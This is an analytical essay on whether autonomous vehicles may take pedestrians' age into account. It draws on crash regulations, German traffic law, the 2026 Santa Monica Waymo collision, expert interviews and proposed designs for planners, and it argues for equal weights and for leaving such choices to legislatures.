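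Finding a person is also easier than judging their age. Children made up only about 3% of the labelled pedestrians in Li and colleagues' photographs. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of children and mistakes 5% of adults for children. Among 1,000 pedestrians, 30 of them children, it would label 27 children and about 48 adults as children. Only 36% of the people with that label would be children, far below the 67% that the car needs at a weight of 1.5. Near a school, where perhaps half the pedestrians are children, the same classifier would be right about 95% of the time. A rule that spared children would work best where children are common. Elsewhere, it would often send the car towards an old person to save an adult mistaken for a child.

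Newer systems use general-purpose AI models for this judgment. *VLM-VPI* (Pu, Xie and Liu, 2026) presents a driving system in which one model describes the camera image in words, including how old a pedestrian looks. A language model then uses this description and a record of how the car and the pedestrian have moved to predict whether the pedestrian will give way and to classify them as a child, an adult or a senior. The team ran the system in a simulator and also tested its predictions on 24 real street scenes recorded in Toronto. It correctly predicted whether the person would give way in all eight scenes with adults, seven of the eight with seniors and six of the eight with children. Children were again the hardest group, though eight scenes per group are very few and these results don't measure how well the system judges age.

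Once the language model has predicted that someone will step out, a fixed table determines how hard the car brakes, and the car doesn't steer around the person. The model doesn't decide whom to hit, so how such a model would answer Lin's dilemma doesn't affect what this car does. It would matter if engineers let a language model choose the manoeuvre. They would need a much faster model, because Pu and colleagues' system consults its language model only when the pedestrian is less than 15 metres away, a distance a car covers in 1.8 seconds at 30 km/h.

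### Braking before swerving

Even a car that could tell everyone's age might not be allowed to swerve. UN Regulation 157 sets the approval rules for automated lane-keeping systems, which drive on certain roads but can ask a human to take over. According to Hölzer's summary, such a system may swerve to avoid a collision only under three conditions. Swerving must be at least as safe as braking for the people in the car and other road users. It must not cause a collision with anyone in the car's predicted path. It also must not force a vehicle in the other lane to brake so hard that its driver can't cope.

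The second condition excludes nearly every choice between victims. If a child is in front of the car and an old person is in the next lane, the car may not swerve, however much weight its designers give to children. It also may not swerve if the two change places. Read literally, the condition would forbid the car in Lin's case to turn either way, so it would go straight and kill both people. The regulation's drafters were presumably thinking of ordinary traffic, not a case designed to make going straight the worst option.

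The regulation doesn't apply directly to fully driverless cars, but Hölzer argues the difference hardly matters in an emergency, when no human has time to take over. He also thinks Germany's Act on Autonomous Driving leads to a similar result, because a car can reduce harm by swerving only if it can predict the outcome fairly well.

Hölzer doubts that cars can make such predictions. A car that leaves its lane may meet people it hasn't detected, and the people it has detected may jump the wrong way. If it leaves the road, it may lose grip, roll over or hit an obstacle. Braking in a straight line reduces the energy of the crash and creates fewer new dangers. He adds that such dilemmas would mostly arise because somebody had broken the law, and that it is questionable to endanger a law-abiding person in the next lane for the lawbreaker's sake. He concludes that braking should be the default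 until cars can manage these uncertainties.

The uncertainty also weakens the worked example. The 0.30 risk of staying on course is based on a car and a child the sensors have already detected, but the 0.40 risk of swerving depends on how two pedestrians and the surrounding traffic will react to a sudden manoeuvre, so a designer should trust the second figure less. But uncertainty alone can't justify braking in every case, since staying in lane also has uncertain results, and the regulation lets a car steer into a lane that is clearly empty.

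Braking also affects age groups differently. When a car brakes, the person in front of it bears most of the remaining risk, and children step out without looking more often than adults do. A car that always braked and never swerved into anyone would comply with the ban on considering age, but children might make up a large share of the people it hit.

### Whether the dilemma ever occurs

David Twohig, who has worked for Waymo, calls the trolley problem a myth, according to Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir*, a French article from August 2026. He says that, in theory, a self-driving car could never face an accident it can't prevent.

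A collision in California seven months earlier shows that the theory is too optimistic. At about 8.30 am on 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old girl got out of a car queuing near her school in Santa Monica and hurried across the road between it and the large Chevrolet ahead. An empty Waymo coming the other way at 17 mph braked, but the front right of the car hit her. She got up, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries. The Santa Monica Daily Press's *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school* gives this account from the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States.

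Waymo says its car had slowed to under 6 mph when it hit her, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026). The 14 mph figure comes from Waymo's own model. If both figures are right, the car struck her with less than a fifth of the energy it would have had at 14 mph, because energy rises with the square of speed.

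The car apparently couldn't stop in time once the girl appeared, but nothing in the published account suggests that it had to choose between her and somebody else. The collision shows that a self-driving car can't always prevent an accident, but not how often a car must choose a victim. Twohig is right to the extent that most serious crashes will look more like this one than like Lin's case.

A better reply to the claim that cars never choose is that they distribute small risks all the time. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Autonomous driving new algorithm distributes risk fairly* points out that a car's ordinary decisions about when to brake and how much distance to keep expose some road users to more risk than others. Poszler (2024), in *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems*, treats keeping a distance and choosing whom to hit in a crash as the same kind of decision, because both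 affect how fairly risk is distributed among people in traffic.

Suppose a cyclist has a one in 100 million chance of dying each time a self-driving car overtakes. A fleet that overtook cyclists a billion times a year would kill about ten a year. If the manufacturer made its cars overtake a little closer to the oncoming lane, they would kill fewer cyclists and perhaps more people in oncoming vehicles. The engineers who set the overtaking distance therefore choose between groups of victims, even though no car ever has to choose between two people it is certain to kill.

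Using age in these everyday settings would affect far more people than a rule for unavoidable collisions would. A company could fully comply with the ban on using age in emergencies and still have its cars pass slightly closer to old people than to children on every street.

### Age as evidence of risk

Five days after the Santa Monica collision, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, opened an investigation. According to its notice, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the agency is examining whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" beforehand given, among other things, how close it was to the school during drop-off hours and the presence of young pedestrians. The regulator thus treats the presence of children as something a driving system should respond to.

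The Waymo car would probably have avoided the girl if it had kept to the nearby school zone's 15 mph limit for a few more seconds. According to Waymo's figures, it braked from 17 mph to 6 mph before hitting her. The distance a car needs to brake depends on the square of its speed, and this braking reduced that square by 17² − 6², or 253. The square of 15 is only 225, so the same braking over the same distance would have stopped a car going 15 mph before it reached her, assuming she came into view at the same distance. The car was driving legally, since the speed limit at the point of impact was 25 mph. The edge of the school zone was about 40 feet behind that point, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press.

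An age detector wouldn't have helped, because the girl was hidden until she ran out. The useful evidence was the school, the time of day and the queue of cars, and a car that slows down for those protects everyone on the street. Other traffic rules, such as stopping for a school bus, don't require a car to estimate anyone's age either. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists another case from that January, in which a Waymo passed a school bus in Austin, Texas, while pupils were getting on.

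German law refers to age directly. Section 3(2a) of the road traffic regulations requires drivers to rule out any danger to children, people in need of help and older people, in particular by slowing down and being ready to brake. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act requires a driverless car to follow the rules for drivers and forbids it to weigh lives by personal characteristics. A manufacturer must therefore build a car that uses age to decide when to take extra care but not to weigh one life against another.

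The two duties are compatible, because age serves a different purpose in each. A driver can slow down near an eight-year-old because the child is more likely to run into the road, without thinking that her life is worth more than an adult's. An old man is more likely to cross slowly, or to die if the car hits him. Section 3(2a) protects both of them and doesn't rank one above the other. They each get more care than a healthy man of 40 because the same driving puts them in more danger.

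Mistakes about age are also much less serious here. A car that slows down because it has mistaken a short adult for a child delays its passenger by a few seconds, whereas one that swerves into an old woman because of the same mistake may kill her. A car can therefore be cautious on weak evidence, without being 67% sure of someone's age, when the only harm is a short delay.

Such caution might look like Pu and colleagues' system, in which the car starts emergency braking when an adult who seems about to step out is 9.35 metres away. It multiplies that distance by 1.2 for a senior and by 1.4, to about 13 metres, for a child. The team compared these distances with uniform ones in 60 simulated scenarios per age group, counting how often the car came within two seconds of a collision.

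| Pedestrian | Near misses with uniform margins | Near misses with margins adjusted for age |
|---|---|---|
| Child | 10 | 4 |
| Adult | 2 | 2 |
| Senior | 11 | 5 |

The wider margins brought children and seniors closer to the safety that adults already had, without making them safer than adults, as one would expect of a system that corrects for danger. Designers who widened the margins because they valued children more might have continued until children were the safest group. A multiplier of 1.6 reduced the children's near misses only from four to three, and Pu and colleagues rejected it because the car would intervene earlier and for longer. They did not make the simulated children behave more erratically than the simulator's standard pedestrians, so the experiment can't show how large the margin should be for real children.

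A manufacturer could avoid the question of age by having its cars give everyone the margin they would give a child. That would be simpler, and it would protect tall children whom the software mistakes for adults. It would also slow traffic, which a city might well accept on residential streets.

### When frailty favours the old

A car can also use age as evidence during the crash itself, but there it favors sparing the older person, the opposite of what most people want. Once both people are in the car's way, age no longer helps predict who will run into the road, but it still helps estimate how likely each is to survive the impact.

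The worked example may depend entirely on this. Suppose the car has a 50% chance of hitting the person on whichever side it takes, and the impact would kill 60% of children and 80% of old people. This gives the original risks of 0.30 and 0.40. A planner that weights both lives equally and uses age to estimate severity stays on course and endangers the child, because the old person is more likely to die if hit. With the same equal weights, a planner that leaves age out of its estimate of severity, like Geisslinger and colleagues', would rate the two options equally bad.

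Defenders of that car can say that it ranks nobody. It counts each death equally and reduces the number of deaths, and it would apply the same rule to a frail child and a robust old man if it could recognise them. But people have a complaint if the car steers towards them because they are more likely to survive a crash. The parents of a child hit for this reason would probably still object, even if the designers had never said her life was worth less. The same rule would also make a car that had to hit one of two cyclists choose the one wearing a helmet.

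Using frailty in a crash is therefore harder to defend than using it to decide when to slow down, even though neither involves judging anyone's worth. It also conflicts with a strict reading of Rule 9, and it does not help people who want the car to spare the girl. To get that result in this example, designers would have to raise her risk weight, which means counting her death as worse than the old person's.

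### When extra room for a child endangers someone else

Slowing down for a child delays the passenger, but moving away from her may bring the car closer to somebody else. On a narrow street with a child on the left pavement and an old man on the right, the car can keep to the middle or move towards the man. These invented figures give the risk of death in each position, per ten million passes.

| Position of the car | Child | Old man | Total |
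|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Half a metre towards the man | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| One metre towards the man | 1 | 5 | 6 |

When the car is in the middle of the street, the child is in more danger than the man because she is more likely to step out. Moving half a metre away from her reduces the total risk from six to five, so a planner that weights both people's risks equally would make the move. This raises the man's risk by half, partly because of the child's age, but the car hasn't treated his life as less important. If he were drunk and swaying at the edge of the kerb while the child stood holding her father's hand, the same program would move the car towards the child.

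If the car moves a full metre instead of half a metre, the child's risk falls by one more and the man's rises by two, so the total goes back up to six. The planner would choose the full metre over the half metre only if the child's weight were above 2. Her behaviour could not justify the extra half metre, because the figures already account for it. Designers who programmed the car to move that far would be ranking the two lives, even if they called it a safety margin.

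This suggests a test for any use of age. The test is whether the car would behave differently if people's ages changed but their chance of being hit and the likely severity of their injuries stayed the same. If it would, its designers have used age as a measure of worth. Otherwise, age was only evidence about danger. The test identifies the uses of age that rank lives, but using age as evidence can still be unfair, as the example of frailty shows.

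The distinction therefore still holds when giving a child extra room moves risk to someone else, provided the planner counts that person's risk in full. Pu and colleagues' experiment counted only encounters between the car and the pedestrian. It didn't measure whether braking earlier for children made a crash with a following car more likely, so it can't show whether the wider margins reduced the total risk to everyone.

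An outside observer would find it difficult to tell whether a margin is based on evidence or preference. An engineer who wanted to favour children could leave all the official weights at 1 and exaggerate the probability that a child will run into the road. The car would then move the full metre, though its code would contain no explicit ranking by age. To detect this, a regulator would have to compare the planner's predictions with how often children of that apparent age step into the road, and check how the margins affect the risk to people on the other side of the street.

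## What should designers do when the code and the intuition disagree?

An engineer could secretly bias a car's predictions to favour children, or a parliament could pass a law that gives children a higher risk weight. The cars might behave identically in both cases, but the engineer would have made a decision that wasn't theirs to make.

### Who may decide what

Engineers should decide how a car detects pedestrians, predicts their movements and brakes, because they can measure which methods work. They also have to interpret unclear rules in good faith. Their employer decides, within the law, where its cars drive, how fast they go and how much to spend on sensors. A regulator turns statutes into tests and keeps cars that fail them off the road. But none of them has special knowledge of how to weigh an old woman's death against a child's. If anyone may settle that for everybody on the street,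 it is a legislature acting within the constitution, because it answers to pedestrians as well as passengers.

Suppose a company's ethics team agrees on a child's weight of 1.5, while in another country parliament votes for the same weight after a year of hearings. In the second country, every manufacturer would have to use the weight, and anyone could look it up. People in their eighties could testify, campaign against the bill's supporters and ask a court to strike it down. Old people living on the company's routes would have had none of these chances, and many of them wouldn't be its customers, so they couldn't boycott it either. Publishing the weight would help, since people could then complain about it, but the company would be free to ignore them.

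Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025), in *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, propose a way for society to set such weights. The software would score each possible outcome by attributes such as physical harm, legality and moral responsibility:

U(x) = Σ w_i · u_i(A_i(x))

A_i(x) is the level of attribute i in outcome x, u_i converts that level into a score, and w_i is the attribute's weight. A legislature or other governing body would appoint people to represent society, and these representatives would rate the attributes and suggest any that were missing.

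The team wants every weight to have an explanation, so it treats age only as a possible sign of something else, such as vulnerability or a fair innings. Anyone who wanted an age weight would have to give the reason behind it. But the team's own trial shows how easily a sample can be unrepresentative. The team recruited 100 people, largely on a campus, and all were under 35.

### Obeying the code is not enough

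An engineer might object that this makes obedience too easy, because "I complied" is a poor answer to the parents of a girl who died because the code was wrong. The objection is right that engineers are still responsible for what they build when they follow the code. If a law required cars to aim for disabled people, for example, engineers should refuse to implement it.

But refusing to build something is different from secretly building something else. An engineer who thinks Rule 9 is wrong can argue inside the company, write to the regulator, speak publicly or resign. All of these keep the disagreement visible and leave the decision with people voters can remove. If the engineer secretly adds an age weight and is mistaken, the families of the old people killed because of it may never learn why they died. The ban on weighing lives by age is also unlike a law that targets disabled people,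 since a car that ignores age singles nobody out.

The objection is stronger where the code gives no guidance. An engineer who follows Rule 9 still has to choose between, say, braking in lane and picking a direction at random, and can't blame the code for that choice.

### How experts answer when pressed

*All things equal* (Milford, Malgir and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 46 people who design, deploy or regulate self-driving cars. The researchers describe it as the first empirical study of these experts' ethical opinions. Thirty-three of the interviewees had direct experience of developing the cars, ten had more general experience in AI or automation, and three worked for regulators. Just over half belonged to a Swiss group and the rest to an international one, mostly from Western countries.

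The interviewers described two crashes. In the first, a car comes round a blind bend and must hit one of two pedestrians, about whom the expert knows nothing. In the second, a boulder falls in front of the car. The car can hit the boulder and kill the passenger, or mount the pavement and kill a pedestrian. The interviewers then tried to change each expert's mind by altering details, such as adding people, changing someone's age, making someone pregnant or putting a pedestrian on the wrong side of the road.

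Thirteen experts kept both answers and eight changed both. Six changed only their answer about the bend, and two only their answer about the boulder. Eleven wavered without committing to a new position, and six avoided the question. One of those six suggested tossing a coin, but added that people should "stop the technology" if cars had to do so more than very rarely.

The most common reason, which 17 experts gave, was saving more lives. Ten thought obeying the rules of the road mattered most, and ten cited responsibility for the risk. Eight experts would keep their answer about the boulder because the passenger had chosen to travel by car and the pedestrian hadn't. One applied this reasoning even to children in the car, since their parents had accepted the danger for them. Five experts wanted to consider whether the victims were good people, and three would always protect the passengers.

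Age didn't emerge as a theme, although the interviewers sometimes varied it. One expert wanted to know how valuable each person was to society but rejected age as a guide, because an old person can contribute a lot and a young person little. This is only weak evidence that experts consider age irrelevant. The interviewers chose each change based on what the expert had just said, so Milford and colleagues can't compare the influence of different features.

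The interviews give a reason not to leave the decision to individual engineers. One expert would have the car hit a paedophile rather than a good person, while another would have it stay on the road no matter who died. If each programmed a car, a pedestrian's survival would depend on which expert had programmed the one they met. Commercial interests also influenced one expert, who leaned towards saving a bus full of schoolchildren partly because it would be better for the company's public relations.

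### Rules that software can follow

A legislature that wants to make the decision itself has to write a rule that engineers can program. In *Automated Vehicle Regulation Needs to Speak to Code, Not to Humans* (2025), Sütfeld, Bronson and Kirchmair argue that German and European rules don't do this. They analyse three traffic scenarios in which ethical, legal and practical demands conflict. The rules use abstract language meant for human readers, but a car has incomplete information about its surroundings and can only estimate what will happen next. If regulators don't translate that language into numbers, manufacturers will, and the three researchers argue that private companies shouldn't make ethical decisions that affect public safety.

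Germany's ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics applies when a car can't avoid endangering one life or another. But even overtaking a cyclist endangers a life very slightly, and the statute doesn't specify how likely a death must be before the ban applies. An engineer could use age weights in all ordinary driving if the threshold were set at one in ten, but almost nowhere if it were set at one in ten million.

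A regulator could avoid the threshold by turning the test for ranking lives into a rule that software can check:

*If every person's probability of being hit and the severity of the collision stay the same for every manoeuvre, the car must choose the same manoeuvre whatever their ages.*

If a car sometimes chooses at random, the probability of each manoeuvre would have to stay the same. The regulator would still have to decide whether the car may use frailty to estimate severity.

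Paulo and Kirchmair also say that regulation "needs to talk to code". According to Hölzer, they recommend precise instructions that restrain companies' self-interest but leave engineers room to find good technical solutions. The instructions should cover place, time, responsibility, the available options and, above all, probabilities, including how to balance them. Their overarching principle is to reduce risk. Cars should also put people before property, ignore personal characteristics, save the greatest number, obey traffic rules, and limit active interference and deliberate killing.

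These recommendations can conflict, for example when a car can save two people only by swerving into one. Hölzer considers the agenda reasonable but too brief to solve the practical problems. The agenda is most definite about age, since ignoring personal characteristics leaves little to weigh.

Some traffic rules are harder to make precise. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) calls it daunting to encode the full traffic code of even one jurisdiction and keep it up to date. Software can also follow a rule too rigidly. If a car never creeps forward at a junction because doing so is sometimes a violation, it might wait there forever.

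### Comparing the designs

Designers can combine a ban on weighing lives by age with various decision rules, or they can give age a limited role. The table compares six designs under German law.

| Design | Lawful in Germany? | Fairness | Predictability | Ease of testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age never an input | Yes, if everyone gets the care due to a child | Ignores age but needs a decision rule | Depends on that rule | Easy to inspect, though height can reveal age |
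| No age weighting, then fewest people hit | Probably | Lowers most people's risk | High if the car counts correctly | Moderate |
| Stay in lane and brake | Yes | Singles nobody out but may hit more children | Very high | Easy |
| Random choice | Probably | Gives equal chances | Low in any one crash | Easy in simulation, hard after a crash |
| Small age weight for large gaps | No | Disadvantages the old | Low when ages are uncertain | Hard |
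| Age as a tie-breaker | No | Disadvantages the old in close cases | Low when risks are uncertain | Hard |

Excluding age from the software altogether goes too far. Germany's road traffic regulations require extra care around children and older people, so a car that couldn't estimate age would have to be as careful around every pedestrian as around a child. Engineers also need age labels during development. Hölzer points out that developers must label different groups in the training data to help a system detect them better. The ban should therefore cover how the planner weighs lives and leave engineers free to use age in training and testing.

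Minimising the number of people hit settles the choice only when the groups differ in size. In Lin's case, the car hits one person whether it swerves left or right, so it needs a second rule to choose a direction. The car also has to count people hit rather than expected deaths, because older people are frailer and counting deaths would make age a factor again.

Engineers can easily check a random choice in a simulator by running the same crash 10,000 times. After one real crash, an investigator can't tell from the result whether the car chose whom to hit at random or by age. The car would have to store the random number it used so that the investigator could reproduce the decision.

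The last two designs are more alike than they look. Let r be each person's risk of death if the car goes their way. If the child has a weight of w and the old person a weight of 1, the car spares the child whenever:

r_old < w × r_child

Exact ties almost never happen on a real road, so a tie-breaker needs a margin within which risks count as equal. If the car treats the old person's risk as equal whenever it is less than 5% above the child's, it behaves as if the child had a weight of 1.05. If the car's estimates are so rough that designers set the margin at 20%, the weight rises to 1.2. Of the ways to favour children, a tie-breaker still adds the fewest deaths. But in Lin's case the risks are equal, so the car would always kill the grandmother.

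The most defensible program combines several of the lawful designs. By default, the car brakes in its lane and steers out only into space it detects as empty. If staying in lane would hit more people than turning, and everyone who might be hit is already in danger, the car takes the path that hits the fewest people and chooses at random between equal paths. This would save one person in Lin's case without considering age, and would never send the car towards somebody safe on the pavement. Until cars can reliably identify such situations, designers should keep only the default, which is close to what Hölzer recommends.

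### A procedure for designers

Some designers will still believe that the car should spare the child. The seven steps below draw on existing laws and proposals, but combining them in this order is an inference.

1. **Check the binding law.** In the EU, approval depends on the car obeying local traffic rules, according to *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024). A defective design can also make the manufacturer liable. If the law forbids an age weight, the designers must leave it out, whatever the later steps show.

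2. **Ask whether the principle covers the case.** A ban on weighing lives doesn't cover slowing down near a school. This step applies Richardson's idea of specifying norms.

3. **Look for a design that avoids the conflict.** Lower speeds and better detection of children protect the girl without endangering the grandmother. Hölzer's argument for braking supports this step, but it is an inference that designers should try it before debating the intuition.

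4. **Test the intuition.** Designers should ask whether it is stable, impartial, informed, supported by a good reason and consistent with their other judgments. Rawls and Savulescu and colleagues supply most of these tests. Having a company's designers apply them is an inference.

5. **Take any remaining conflict to the rule-maker.** Kriebitz and colleagues want legislators and courts to settle such questions, as do Sütfeld, Bronson and Kirchmair in their call for better regulation. It is an inference that the company should keep everyone's weight equal while it waits, even where no law requires this.

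6. **Record the reasons.** The 2024 paper on traceable specifications derives a car's behaviour from statutes, legal commentaries and court cases, so that engineers can trace it back to them. Recording the designs the company rejected, and who objected, is an inference.

7. **Audit the car's behaviour for hidden age effects.** Hölzer warns that unequal treatment can stay hidden unless engineers assess results separately for different groups. Extending this from detection to the choice of manoeuvre is an inference.

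In the first of the audit's two parts, engineers should take simulated emergencies and swap the people's ages while holding each person's probability of being hit and severity of injury fixed. If the planner has no random element, a single changed manoeuvre is enough to show that it ranks lives by age. If it sometimes chooses at random, engineers would need about 1,600 runs with each arrangement of ages to have a good chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 55% in how often the car turns towards the old person.

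For the second part, they keep everything as it would be on the road and compare how often the complete system fails to detect or hits people of each age. A car could pass the first part and still hit more children because its cameras miss them. Hölzer calls unequal treatment discrimination only when it is wrongful. Some unequal treatment comes from physical limits on sensors, which engineers can reduce but not eliminate. He thinks policymakers must decide how much is acceptable.

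### Munich and Arizona

An operator may soon face this problem in Munich. In November 2026, Uber and the Chinese company Momenta began carrying selected customers there with a safety operator on board, according to Dernbach's *Robotaxis* (2026). Waymo's *Servus München* (2026) announces plans to open a fully autonomous service to the public towards the end of 2027. According to Kizilirmak's *Robotaxis in Deutschland* (2026), a commercial service needs approval for the vehicle and its operating area, registration for road use and a passenger transport permit.

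Suppose an operator wants to serve Munich and a city in Arizona. Authority in the United States is divided, and states regulate licensing, insurance and road rules. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) contrasts California's strict testing requirements with the more permissive approach in Arizona and Texas. If neither Arizona nor the city has a rule on age in crashes, one of the operator's engineers might propose giving children a weight of 1.5 there but not in Munich.

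In Munich, the law forbids weighting people by age, which settles the first two steps. In Arizona, the operator finds no ban, but it may have promised in its published principles to treat everyone equally, and that promise would cover the proposal too. Any engineer who belongs to the IEEE must also consider its code of ethics.

The third step removes most of the conflict in both cities. The operator can slow its cars near schools, improve their detection of small pedestrians and give everyone more room on residential streets. It can also adopt the same default of braking in lane. The remaining conflict is a very rare choice between people who are all already in danger.

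The operator can't claim when it tests the intuition that Americans clearly support the engineer, because most participants in Bigman and Gray's second study wanted cars to ignore age. No one has consulted old people in the Arizona city about a weight that could get them killed. In the earlier worked example, the same weight led to ten more deaths in a hundred emergencies. The engineer has a serious reason for the proposal, but that doesn't entitle the company to act on it.

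The engineer can still take the argument to people who are rewriting the rules. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) reports that the European Commission plans targeted changes to vehicle approval and that the framework is "still in flux". According to Tsipursky's *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026), NHTSA said in July 2026 that it was speeding up work on the first US federal performance standards for automated vehicles. The operator could ask both bodies to consider giving children priority, and invite organisations that represent older people to respond. Until one of them changes the rules, every person's weight stays at 1 in both cities.

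According to the truck maker Traton, German law requires the operator to store data on conflict scenarios, unplannable lane changes and evasive manoeuvres, among other events, and authorities can request it. The operator should store the same data in Arizona, where it would help show that the car didn't aim at anyone because of their age.

Tsipursky also wants manufacturers to demonstrate what their cars do in exceptional situations and explain it to the public in plain language. He is mainly concerned with emergency crews, police directions and blocked lanes, but the explanation could easily include a sentence on age. The operator could tell residents of both cities: "Our cars take extra care around children and older people, but in an emergency they never use age to decide whom to hit."

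### Should cars behave differently abroad?

A car must obey German signs and speed limits in Munich and American ones in Arizona, so some variation between countries is unavoidable. Hölzer argues that policymakers must also account for the different cultures where the cars operate. If Arizona's legislature debated an age rule, heard from older residents and adopted one that survived in court, the operator would have a much better reason to use an age weight there than it has now. The operator could also decline to run cars there if it found the rule unacceptable.

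A legislature that has passed no law on age weighting has not voted to allow it. A company that adjusted its weights to match each region's survey results would be making law where the legislature had not.

The engineer could reply that equal weights are also a choice, and that the operator is imposing German ethics on Arizona. The operator does have to choose, since the car will do something in every emergency. But equal weights are easier to justify to whoever is hit, and the operator can change this default once the legislature acts.

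Using one set of weights also has a practical advantage. If the Arizona software had an age weight and the Munich software didn't, one wrong setting during an update could put an unlawful program on German streets. The operator would also have to repeat much of its crash testing for each version. A child visiting Arizona from Munich would have a different claim to protection there, and her parents would have no reason to suspect it.
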